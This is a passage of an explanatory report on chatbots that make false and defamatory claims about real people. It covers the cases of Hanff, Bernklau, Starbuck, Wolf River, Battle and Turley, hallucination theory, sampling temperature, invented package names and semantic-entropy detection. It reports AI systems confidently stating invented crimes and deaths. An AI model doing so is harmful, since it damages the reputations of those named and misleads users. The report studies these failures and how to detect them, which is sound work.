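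ChatGPT later stopped saying that Hanff was dead. He attributed this to people telling ChatGPT that he was alive, but that is doubtful, because a correction typed into one conversation does not ordinarily change the model for other users. OpenAI could have used such conversations in later training or changed the system after the publicity. OpenAI had not answered his letter when he wrote the article.

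### Claims that returned after the company acted

The German journalist Martin Bernklau has reported on court cases in Tübingen for decades. In 2024, he typed his name and location into Copilot, Microsoft's successor to the Bing chatbot, and it presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. The AI Incident Database lists a report from the German technology site heise with a headline about Copilot turning a court reporter into a child molester.

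Microsoft tried to remove the false entries, but they were back after a few days, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which cites the German broadcaster SWR. If so, the falsehoods were not limited to one conversation, and Microsoft failed to stop them even though it knew about them. The summary does not say whether Copilot repeated the same accusations or made similar new ones, or how many people checked. No court examined the matter. A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database adds that the public prosecutor in Tübingen declined to press charges because no real person had written the accusations.

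Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, made a similar allegation against Meta. In August 2024, a motorcycle dealer posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot linked Starbuck to the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day. In his complaint to a Delaware court in April 2025, he alleged that he had alerted Meta promptly and that the chatbot kept producing false claims about him for months.

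The complaint also alleges that Meta suppressed Starbuck's name. The chatbot began to decline written questions about him, but the voice version of Meta AI later repeated the Capitol accusation. ChatGPT similarly stopped at Hood's name while the API still allowed it, but in Starbuck's case, he says, the voice version repeated the falsehood itself. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and acknowledged that Meta's fix had not solved the underlying problem. Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025. No court decided how often the claim had appeared, but Kaplan's apology supports Starbuck's account that it continued after the first fix.

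Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. According to his complaint, Google's chatbot Bard falsely connected him with the white nationalist Richard Spencer in 2023, and later Google models generated false accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. Google replied that most of the claims concerned Bard's 2023 errors, which it had addressed, and that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to produce misleading statements. Even on Starbuck's account, the evidence points partly to varying falsehoods, since a fix for the Spencer claim would not have stopped another model from generating an assault accusation two years later.

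### Persistent answers from Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google in 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. It alleges that a summary contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. The company says customers cited the summary when they cancelled contracts.

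If several customers saw the accusation on different days, it recurred in the sense that matters to Wolf River, but the customers may not have received separately generated answers. A search engine can store a generated summary and show it to many people, so a thousand appearances could come from a single run of the model. If Google did this, a count of screenshots would overstate how often the model repeated the accusation.

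When Lambert described the dispute in *Defamation in the AI Age*, Google had moved the case from state to federal court, and Wolf River's July 2025 request to send it back was still pending. That argument was about which court should hear the case, not how often the summary appeared.

Jimmy Keene, a former drug dealer whose undercover work in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has also sued Google, alleging that its AI kept making false claims about him. Dated screenshots can show that a claim persisted, but estimating what share of users saw it also requires a record of the answers that left it out.

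### When the chatbot finds the falsehood online

In the Post's test, Bing repeated the accusation against Turley. It drew on published sources as well as what its model had learned, and cited, among others, a column that Turley had published in USA Today on Monday, before the Post's reporters questioned it on Tuesday and Wednesday. The reporters concluded that coverage of ChatGPT's error appeared to have led Bing to repeat it.

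The column denied the accusation at length, but it contained nearly everything needed to repeat it: Turley's name, the alleged harassment, the trip to Alaska and the invented newspaper article. A model that uses retrieval writes its answer partly from passages in the pages its search finds. A question about harassment by law professors will naturally bring up an article about a professor accused of harassment. If the model repeats the accusation but omits the statement that it was false, the reader gets the original falsehood, now with a real source cited for it.

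A false claim that the model picks up from search results can repeat often, even if the model would never make it up again on its own. Everyone who asks gets answers based on much the same pages, so the repeat rate depends heavily on what the search finds. The rate may rise when newspapers cover the complaint and fall when other pages outrank that coverage. Removing a learned error from the model would not help while searches still returned the accusation. Coverage can also enter the training text of later models, which might then repeat the accusation without searching.

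This puts people like Turley in an awkward position, because the obvious way to correct a falsehood is to publish a denial. But a denial does not always backfire. Wilding thought the publicity about Hood's complaint had partly repaired Hood's reputation. It also meant that any chatbot searching the web could find many articles describing Hood as the whistleblower.

In Bernklau's case, the false claims may have come from pages that did not accuse him of anything. He suspected that the source was his own court reports, which put his name next to descriptions of abuse, violence and fraud. If Copilot found those reports whenever someone asked about him, it could mistake the author for the defendant each time. The sources it displayed do not fit that explanation well. According to The Decoder, they included videos about a Hitler museum and the Nuremberg trials and one of a footballer singing the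 national anthem, and only the fourth linked video was from Bernklau. Copilot may have retrieved his articles without citing them, or its model may have formed the association during training.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask the same model with web search switched off. If the accusation disappears, it probably came from the search, but if it remains, the model can produce it without searching. Neither the Post's article nor The Decoder's reports such a comparison. The early ChatGPT cases are easier to interpret because the free version did not search the web, so it could not have looked up Hanff's post or the news about Hood.

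### Two men called Battle

A chatbot can also repeat the same falsehood when it merges two people. Jeffery Battle is an American aerospace educator and Air Force veteran. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently, received an 18-year prison sentence after trying to join the Taliban. The educator sued Microsoft in Maryland in 2023, alleging that Bing had combined the two men in a single biography. The text accurately described the educator's business, then continued with "However, Battle was sentenced" and described the other man's crime.

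Each part was true of one of the men, but Bing joined them and presented the educator and the convict as the same man. Both men's pages were online, and a search for one name could bring up both, so the same mistake could occur whenever someone asked. The details of the falsehood would also be stable, because the offence and sentence came from a real criminal case.

Battle's suit did not establish how often this happened. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024. A falsehood that merges two people can be easier to detect than an invented one, because a reader who finds the other man's biography can see where the conviction came from. Hood and Hanff could not point to another person's biography to explain the false claims about them.

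Wolf River alleges a similar mix-up, although the companies do not share a name. The attorney general had sued solar companies, and Google's summary allegedly said Wolf River was one of them. Such mix-ups can happen even with an uncommon name, if a search returns pages about two subjects and the model confuses them.

### The answers nobody counted

Nobody in these cases recorded how many answers did not contain the falsehood. Suppose five people told Hanff that ChatGPT had declared him dead. The repeat rate in the sample would be 100 per cent if only those five had asked, but 5 per cent if 100 people had asked and the other 95 had received an ordinary biography. Hanff's article is compatible with either rate.

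The published answers are a biased sample, because people are more likely to report something alarming and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that calls an innocent man a criminal than one that describes his job. The bias can also hide repetition. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, according to Fortune (2025). The false claim about Mark Walters reached one recipient, who, as Tedone (2026) notes, concluded that it was false. A single reported answer does not mean that the claim rarely repeated. Few other people may have asked the same question, and if any of them saw the claim and kept quiet, nobody would know.

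Failed attempts to reproduce a claim are useful only if their number is known. If a falsehood appears in 26 per cent of answers, it will be absent from all ten answers in a set of ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ten clean answers would therefore be reasonable evidence against a rate much above 26 per cent, but a claim that appears in one answer in twenty could easily be absent from all of them. TechRadar's "series of questions" and Gizmodo's "multiple rounds" are less informative still, because neither publication says how many answers it received.

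Companies' changes after a complaint also make it harder to tell whether a falsehood repeated. In April 2023, reporters tried to reproduce the claim about Hood after OpenAI had been notified and while a new model was replacing the old one. A correct answer could mean that the original claim had been rare, that OpenAI had fixed it, or that the reporter had used the newer model. To tell these apart, someone would have had to ask the same version the same question many times before and after the complaint, and keep every answer.

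## Statistical theory: which falsehoods repeat and which vary

Let p be the repeat rate of a false claim about a person, and n the number of separate answers people get to the question. On average, np of those answers contain the claim. A single answer does not contain it with probability 1 − p, so none of the n answers contain it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one person sees it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

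If a claim appears in one answer in a thousand and 10,000 people ask, about ten of them will read it, and the chance that nobody does is roughly 1 in 22,000. But a company that investigates a complaint by collecting 100 answers will miss the claim 90 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). It can then truthfully report that it couldn't reproduce the claim, even though other users are still reading it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem for dangerous behaviour in general. A model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They measured each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and found that the highest probability in a sample rises predictably as the sample grows. This let them forecast problems for up to about a thousand times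 as many queries as they had tested. Questions about a person presumably also differ in how likely they are to produce a falsehood, so testing a few phrasings will probably miss the worst one.

The formula for "at least one" assumes that the model generates a new answer each time. If a search engine shows one stored summary to all 10,000 people, the average number who see the false claim is still ten, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody sees it and a 0.1 per cent chance that everybody does.

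### Spread and gathered errors

A model can be wrong every time without repeating itself. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong.

These errors are spread over many wrong answers. Three attempts are too few to show how widely, because even a date with a repeat rate of 50 per cent would appear at most once in three answers half the time. Experiments on repetition therefore ask the same question many more times. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for a general audience, has a similar example in which one chatbot gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. In the paper itself, chatbots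 from three companies, without web search, also gave three different wrong titles, so these systems did not independently invent the same falsehood.

Errors can also concentrate on one or very few wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model always answered 2 or 3, so at least one of those wrong answers came up five or more times.

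The two mistakes have different causes. If Kalai's birthday was missing from the training text, the model could not work it out by reasoning. The letter count could in principle be worked out from the question, but language models process text in chunks, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right number, so a better model can remove this kind of error.

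How much false answers can vary also depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. A birthday question has 364, but "Did Brian Hood go to prison for bribery?" has only one, so every false answer to it is the same. Volokh's question had thousands of possible wrong names, whereas Hood could have played only a few roles in the bribery scandal. This may be another reason the published falsehoods about him agreed on the main point.

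### Facts that appear only once in training

In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala tried to calculate a minimum rate of false statements. Their argument concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to become chatbots. It covers only arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule can supply. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published. A model has to learn the year from text that mentions it, whereas it can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to sums it has never seen.

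The calculation starts with facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose the text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. According to an estimate developed by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in new text from the same sources will concern people whose birthdays were missing from the training text. The idea is that if many facts have appeared only once, there must be many more that have not appeared at all.

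When a base model that imitates its sources well writes about birthdays, about 20 per cent of its statements will also concern such people. It cannot work out their birthdays, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false, even if every statement in the training text was true.

The argument depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often its statements are true. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. A model can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. If it always wrote "I don't know", it would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text.

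Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20 per cent, E is 364 and N is 100 million, the two middle terms add up to about 2 percentage points. The model must then give false answers at a rate of at least about 18 per cent minus δ.

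They derived this from an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Suppose half of the test statements are true and half are randomly chosen false ones. A model that often misclassifies them must also often generate false statements, at a rate at least about twice its misclassification rate. For birthdays it has never seen, the model can do no better than chance, so it misclassifies half of the statements, and nearly all its own guesses at those birthdays are false.

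Real training text does not meet the assumptions behind either proof. The 2025 version assumes error-free training data, questions drawn from the same distribution as those in training, and correct answers chosen at random, so that one person's birthday is no clue to another's. The 2023 version, which does not involve questions, assumes at most one fact per document, far more possible falsehoods than facts, and no unseen claim much more likely than the rest. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, it also defines a fact as something that can occur in the source text, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that is not in Wikipedia.

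Some departures from these assumptions would produce more errors. A model trained on false statements may reproduce them, and if many pages make the same false claim, many of the model's errors will probably repeat it. Others might produce fewer. Kalai and Vempala concede that their minimum may not apply when a document contains several facts, as almost any biography does.

### Whom the errors affect

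In the theory, people whose birthdays appear once in the training data are fairly safe from errors. To show that their minimum error rate could not be much higher, Kalai and colleagues constructed a calibrated model that memorises every answer in its training data, including those it has seen once. For other questions, it either says "I don't know" or picks at random from all possible answers. Its errors therefore fall on people whose birthdays never appear. The birthdays that appear once serve only to estimate how many of those people there are.

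This model also produces the clearest examples of falsehoods that vary. When it guesses the birthday of somebody it has no information about, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, but no wrong date has a repeat rate above 1 in 365. Calibration more or less requires this variation. Suppose a model gave one date a probability of 50 per cent for each of a thousand people whose birthdays it had never seen. To be calibrated, it would have to get roughly 500 of them right, but blind guessing would get about three right. A model whose errors about such facts concentrate on one answer is overconfident.

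Calibration protects much less against falsehoods when a model has some information. Suppose the training text shows that one of two men paid a bribe but doesn't make clear which. A model that gives each man a probability of 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated if it is right in half of all such cases, but it will accuse the innocent man in half of its answers.

The minimum is also an average over all questions, so it doesn't determine how the errors are distributed among people. A wrong birthday counts as much as an invented prison sentence, and a biography counts as one error whether it contains one falsehood or six. Even with a correct estimate of the average, Hood could not work out how often ChatGPT called him a criminal.

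The theory also explains wrong birthdays better than false accusations. Everyone has a birthday, so a model asked for one has to guess or decline. But most people have no criminal conviction, and a model could learn that pattern. A calibrated model asked about an obscure mayor should rarely include a prison sentence in its answer. Volokh's question fits the theory better because it required the model to supply names.

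The Washington Post article that ChatGPT invented about Turley is also hard to explain this way. Kalai and Vempala argue that most articles are mentioned more than once, so a model has no statistical need to make up references. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model also has to store many other kinds of information. None of this explains why a model attaches a particular falsehood to a particular name. Answering that requires looking inside the models.

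### How further training can change repetition

People normally talk to chatbots, which are base models that have been trained further, and this further training can damage calibration. OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in both papers, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before that training and less so afterwards. The prediction that errors about unseen facts will vary widely may therefore not hold for the chatbots people complain about.

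Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers grade models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model always does better on average by guessing, even when its chance of being right is 1 in 365. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of nine points, a guess is worthwhile only if the model is more than 90 per cent sure, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, 2026), makes the same criticism of accuracy scores.

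Such grading may also make falsehoods more likely to repeat. A model gets the highest expected score by always giving the answer most likely to be right. If a base model is slightly more likely to give one wrong date than any other date, training it to maximise its test score will push it towards giving that date every time. The total number of errors may barely change, but the model would repeat one falsehood instead of giving different ones. This is an inference from the grading argument; these papers did not measure it.

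Miscalibration can also reduce falsehoods. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) deliberately miscalibrated models by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, and the models hallucinated less. The effect on a person depends on whether the extra probability goes to a true or a false statement about them.

### Temperature

Companies can also change how often a claim repeats without any new training by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely next words. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely words more probable and the others less so, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word, as *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) describes. The calculation raises each probability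 to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to complete "She was convicted of" and gives "fraud" a probability of 0.5, "bribery" 0.3 and "perjury" 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their total of 0.38 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two people read the same offence rises from 38 to 50 per cent. If all three accusations are false, everyone still reads a false accusation at the lower temperature, but more people read the one about fraud. Near temperature 0, everyone would read the fraud accusation.

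If "fraud" were true and the other two offences false, the same change would reduce the share of false answers from 50 to 34 per cent. A low temperature therefore makes a model more accurate when its most likely answer is correct, but makes it give the same false answer more often when that answer is wrong.

The effect on whole answers is harder to predict because temperature acts on one word at a time. Suppose a model is asked why a councillor left office. It begins with "She was convicted of" 60 per cent of the time and writes "She retired" the other 40 per cent. After "convicted of", it chooses among twenty almost equally likely offences. Retirement is therefore the most likely complete answer, at 40 per cent against about 3 per cent for each conviction. But at a temperature of 0.5, the share of answers that say she was convicted rises from 60 to 69 per cent, because the model chooses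 the opening words before it reaches the offences. Near temperature 0, every answer says she was convicted of whichever offence was slightly more likely than the others, so a claim that had a repeat rate of about 3 per cent appears every time.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature is generally not the same as favouring the likeliest complete answers. In a small numerical example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a temperature of 0.5 leaves 31 per cent of the probability on answers that begin with an uncertain word, while the equivalent adjustment to complete answers leaves 21 per cent. The difference is much larger in the councillor's case, where the adjustment to complete answers would have cut the accusations to about 10 per cent.

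A repeat rate therefore depends on both the model and its settings. Testing a blocked name through the API may give a different rate from the one ChatGPT would show without the block, even if the underlying model is the same.

### A thousand people

Suppose users ask a chatbot 20 times about each of 1,000 people, and 5 per cent of the 20,000 answers contain a false claim about the person. Those 1,000 false answers could be spread across many people or concentrated on relatively few.

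In the even case, every person has a 0.05 chance of a false claim in each answer. Over 20 answers, a person's chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, so about 640 of the 1,000 people are affected, most of them once or twice. In the concentrated case, 100 people have a 0.5 chance of a false claim in each answer and the other 900 have no chance of one. Almost exactly 100 people are affected, each in about ten of their 20 answers.

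| Questions about each person | People affected, even case | People affected, concentrated case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 98 | 75 |
| 5 | 226 | 97 |
| 20 | 642 | 100 |
| 100 | 994 | 100 |

A researcher who asked about each of the thousand people once and found a 5 per cent error rate could not tell the two cases apart. Asking again would distinguish them, because the false answers would keep being about the same people in the concentrated case, but mostly about new people in the even case.

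For a given average p, fewer people are affected when p varies between them. Research on repeated attempts at benchmark problems uses the same arithmetic, with successes in place of falsehoods. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the average chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 minus the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, where p differs from problem to problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the problems with success rates near zero determine how slowly this chance rises when k is large. Similarly, if the other 900 people had very small rates instead of zero, a few new victims would keep appearing long after the first 100 were known.

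If a company filters 100 names and the filter stops every answer about those people, it prevents about 100 of the 1,000 false answers in the even case, whichever names it chooses. In the concentrated case, it prevents all 1,000 if it chooses the right names. If it chooses the names at random, it covers only about ten of the people affected and prevents about 100 false answers, as in the even case.

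Complaints help the company choose which names to filter only if p differs between people. In the concentrated case, all the complaints come from the 100 people whose names need filtering. In the even case, the people who complain were just unlucky, and others are equally likely to be affected next time. If the company filtered the names of 100 complainants and users then asked another 20 questions about each person, the chatbot would still produce about 900 false answers. These would affect about 580 people, including about 230 it had said nothing false about before.

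A mixture of the two is more plausible than either extreme. Suppose 50 people have a p of 0.5 and the other 950 share the remaining false answers equally, each with a p of about 0.026. Filtering the 50 names would prevent half of all false answers, but about 390 other people would still be the subject of at least one false answer.

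## Experiments that put the same question many times

To find out whether a model's false claims are spread over many people or concentrated on a few, researchers have to ask it the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers. Few have done this, and the clearest results concern computer code.

### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages, bundles of ready-made code downloaded by name from a public registry. When a language model generates code, its output sometimes includes an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist. A criminal can register the invented name, upload malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it. The attack works best if many programmers get the same name, so Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models repeated invented names.

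The researchers first had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7 per cent of these recommendations were for packages that were not in the registries' January 2024 lists. For the repetition test, the researchers kept only Python and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama and DeepSeek. They drew 500 prompts at random from those that had produced an invented name, ran each ten more times and counted how often the same invented name came up again.

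| Times the invented name returned in ten repeats | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| Never | 39% |
| Once | 3% |
| Two to nine times | 15% |
| All ten times | 43% |

Spracklen and colleagues report the first and last figures, and that 58 per cent of the names returned more than once. The two middle rows are calculated from these by subtraction. The average repeat rate in the sample was between 46 and 57 per cent, but few names were near the average. If every name had had a repeat rate of 50 per cent, only about one in 1,000 would have returned all ten times (0.5¹⁰), and equally few would never have returned. The models therefore repeated some invented names almost every time and others almost never. All four models showed the same two peaks.

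The sample favours stable names, because a name that appears in every answer is a hundred times as likely to turn up in the first round as one that appears in 1 per cent of answers. The 43 per cent therefore overstates the share of stable names among everything the models might invent. But it does fit the situation of someone who has just seen a falsehood about himself once and wants to know whether it will return.

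Another test in the same study suggests why so many names were stable. When the researchers restricted the models' sampling to the more probable words, the share of invented names rose slightly, by 1.16 per cent on average. It should have fallen if the invented names had come mainly from improbable choices. In many cases the invented name was probably the answer the model was most likely to give, so restricting the sampling further would not have removed it.

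Random choice still affected the results. At the highest temperature OpenAI allowed, 31.8 per cent of the packages GPT-3.5 recommended did not exist, compared with about 6 per cent in the main experiment. The extra inventions were presumably less likely to recur, but the researchers did not run the repetition test at different temperatures.

The models could often recognise package names they had invented. When the researchers asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models were right more than 75 per cent of the time about names from their own code. A model can therefore recommend a package but call it invalid when asked about it directly. This supports the earlier doubt about Ars Technica's test, in which ChatGPT denied that Brian Hood had been in prison.

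### The same invention from different companies

Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models in the earlier study. Of the 2,282 different invented names, 104 (under 5 per cent) came from all five models, far more than would be expected if each model invented names independently. Churilov put each prompt to each model only once, so the study measures agreement between models but not how often any one model repeats a name.

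He suggests two causes. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to a real package by an informal name, and every company's training text includes those pages. The models may also apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by only one character. So if two companies' chatbots make the same false claim about a person, both may have derived it wrongly from the same source in their training text, even with web search switched off.

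The figure of 104 corrects an earlier version of the study, which reported 127 names, partly because it counted correct code as an error. Some packages have one name in the registry and another inside a program, and 26 of the supposedly invented names belonged to such packages. Someone checking a biography could just as easily mistake a true but obscure fact about a local official for an invention.

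### What applies to people

The package study shows that a falsehood produced by random sampling can repeat ten times out of ten. A user who sees a falsehood once can't tell whether it is among the 43 per cent that recurred every time or the 39 per cent that never recurred. There is no reason to think this is limited to software.

The percentages themselves probably don't apply to people. A programming task greatly limits the plausible package names, because a request for code that reads a certain type of file nearly determines the words in the name. An invented life story can vary far more. The prompts also often called for a package, so the model had to name something, whereas it can answer "Who is Brian Hood?" without mentioning a crime. Eugene Volokh's request for professors accused of harassment is closer to the package prompts, although it left the model thousands of names to choose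 from.

Companies also train chatbots to be careful about accusing people, so a chatbot may refuse or answer vaguely instead of stating a falsehood. They have less reason to make a model cautious about recommending a software package. Spracklen and colleagues could also check each package name against a complete registry, but there is no complete record of the facts about a retired teacher.

### Semantic entropy

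Answers about people are harder to compare than package names, which either match or don't. "He went to prison" and "he served a sentence" make the same accusation in different words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that compares meanings. It is meant to warn users that an answer may be made up, without anyone having to know the right answer.

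The method has three steps. The researchers first put the same question to a model several times, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. They then group the answers by meaning. To do this, they ask a second language model whether one answer implies the other and whether the reverse also holds, and put the two answers in one group only if both are true. Finally, they calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

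SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version of the method also uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, but this simpler version performed about equally well.

Take the councillor who retired in the ordinary way, and suppose a researcher asks a model ten times why she left office.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
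|---|---|
| All say she was convicted of fraud | 0 |
| Five say fraud, three bribery, two perjury | 1.03 |
| Each names a different offence | 2.30 |
| All say she retired | 0 |

Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers, so it flags the second and third sets as suspicious. But the first set, in which every answer falsely describes her as a fraudster, gets the same score as the last, in which every answer is true, because the answers in each set agree.

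Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" narrowly, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily. They put consistent errors learned from false training text, and systematic failures of reasoning, in separate categories that their method does not address. The method's success therefore can't show that repeated falsehoods are rare.

The study does show that wrong answers vary more than right ones on average. The researchers tested six models on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, semantic entropy marks the wrong one as less certain 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A version that compared wording instead of meaning did so 69 per cent of the time. To make errors more common, the researchers withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions.

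The remaining 21 per cent includes wrong answers that hardly varied and right answers that varied too much. In one example, some of a model's answers gave only the year a television service began, while others gave the exact date. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer.

### Biographies

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies elsewhere online. They extracted 150 factual claims from these texts and marked each one true or false by hand.

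For each claim in a biography, the researchers had a language model write questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 answered every question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy over those answers together with the original claim. They then averaged the entropy across each claim's questions to score the claim. Generating each biography again would not have worked, because one version might discuss a person's family where another discussed her career.

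The scores separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true. They also beat a more elaborate form of self-assessment, although that method did slightly better once the most suspicious fifth of the claims had been removed. So when GPT-4 produced a falsehood about these people, it often produced a different one the next time. This is the best evidence among the experiments described here that falsehoods about people vary.

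Still, four answers are too few to estimate a repeat rate, and the test ranked claims by how suspect they seemed instead of counting how often each false one came back. The questions can also make answers vary in ways that don't matter. For example, a model might turn the claim that the councillor was convicted in 2009 into the question "When was she convicted?" Four answers with four different years would score as highly uncertain, even though the false conviction was in all of them.

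A slightly older paper, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), introduced the basic method, which generates several passages on the same subject and treats a statement as doubtful if the other passages don't support it. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists three ways to compare the passages: by overlapping words, by a score for similar meaning, and by checking whether they give the same answers to questions. *SelfCheckGPT* tested the method on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people with Wikipedia articles. The method judged whole sentences, even though a sentence can be partly true. That matters in cases like Hood's, where ChatGPT combined a false role with correct names and dates. Like semantic entropy, the method will miss a false accusation that every passage contains.

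### Errors with high certainty

Repeated falsehoods would be a minor gap in these methods if models were rarely certain of something wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by looking only for errors that a model made with high certainty even though it knew the right answer.

The researchers started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly across six attempts. They then placed the same questions in a longer message. In one version, a child asks for help with a difficult school project. In another, two students named Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The model sometimes answered these versions incorrectly. The researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word), the gap between that probability and the next highest, and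 semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold. When certainty meant a high first-word probability, the questions that produced high-certainty errors in the two versions overlapped by 18 to 36 per cent, depending on the model and the set of questions. Random selections from the wrong answers overlapped by only 3 to 13 per cent, so the high-certainty errors did not fall on questions at random. This comparison matches questions rather than answers, so a model could have given a different wrong answer in each version.

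The results also bear on the earlier suggestion that further training makes chatbots' falsehoods more likely to repeat. In one test of the base version of Mistral, a small French model, the first word had a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20 per cent of the errors. In the version trained to follow instructions, it had a probability of at least 0.9 in about 20 per cent of the errors. At a temperature of 1, at least nine out of ten answers to the questions in that second group would begin with the same wrong word.

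Simhi and colleagues then tried filters that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain. The filters let through a considerable share of the errors the model made with certainty, and the filter that compared several sampled answers did worst. A company that relied on disagreement between answers to catch false accusations would likewise stop many of those that vary but miss the stable ones, which reach the most people.

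The study tested only models small enough for researchers to run themselves, and none of its tests used accusations against people. It also left out cases in which a model treats a wrong answer as correct. Alexander Hanff's supposed death may have been such a case, since nothing suggests that ChatGPT gave a different answer when users worded the question differently. The 10 to 40 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how many falsehoods about people are stable.

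### Bing Chat and the elections of 2023

The largest early test with real people's names concerned politicians. From 21 August to 2 October 2023, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat about the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. Local experts coded more than 1,000 prompts, according to AI Forensics' *Prompting Elections*. A third of the answers contained factual errors, and 40 per cent were evasive.

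Many of the errors did not concern anyone's reputation. In an example from AlgorithmWatch's *New research*, Bing Chat put the Freie Wähler, a Bavarian party, at 4 per cent in the polls when the forecasts gave it 12 to 17 per cent. But Bing Chat also invented scandals about candidates. Swissinfo's *How artificial intelligence is fabricating scandals on Swiss politicians* describes false allegations it made against a member of parliament after a request beginning "Explain to me why there are accusations of corruption against". The request assumed that accusations existed, so the example does not show what voters saw when they asked a neutral question.

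When AlgorithmWatch published its final report, it complained that Bing Chat's errors persisted and that its answers were inconsistent, as The Decoder (2023) reported. Both can be true, because a chatbot can keep making errors at the same rate while the errors themselves change. The figure of one third is an average over all the questions, so it doesn't show whether Bing Chat repeated the same scandal about the same candidate. Bing Chat also searched the web, so some of its errors may have started with the pages it found. The percentages describe a chatbot that Microsoft has since replaced.

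### No recent count for named people

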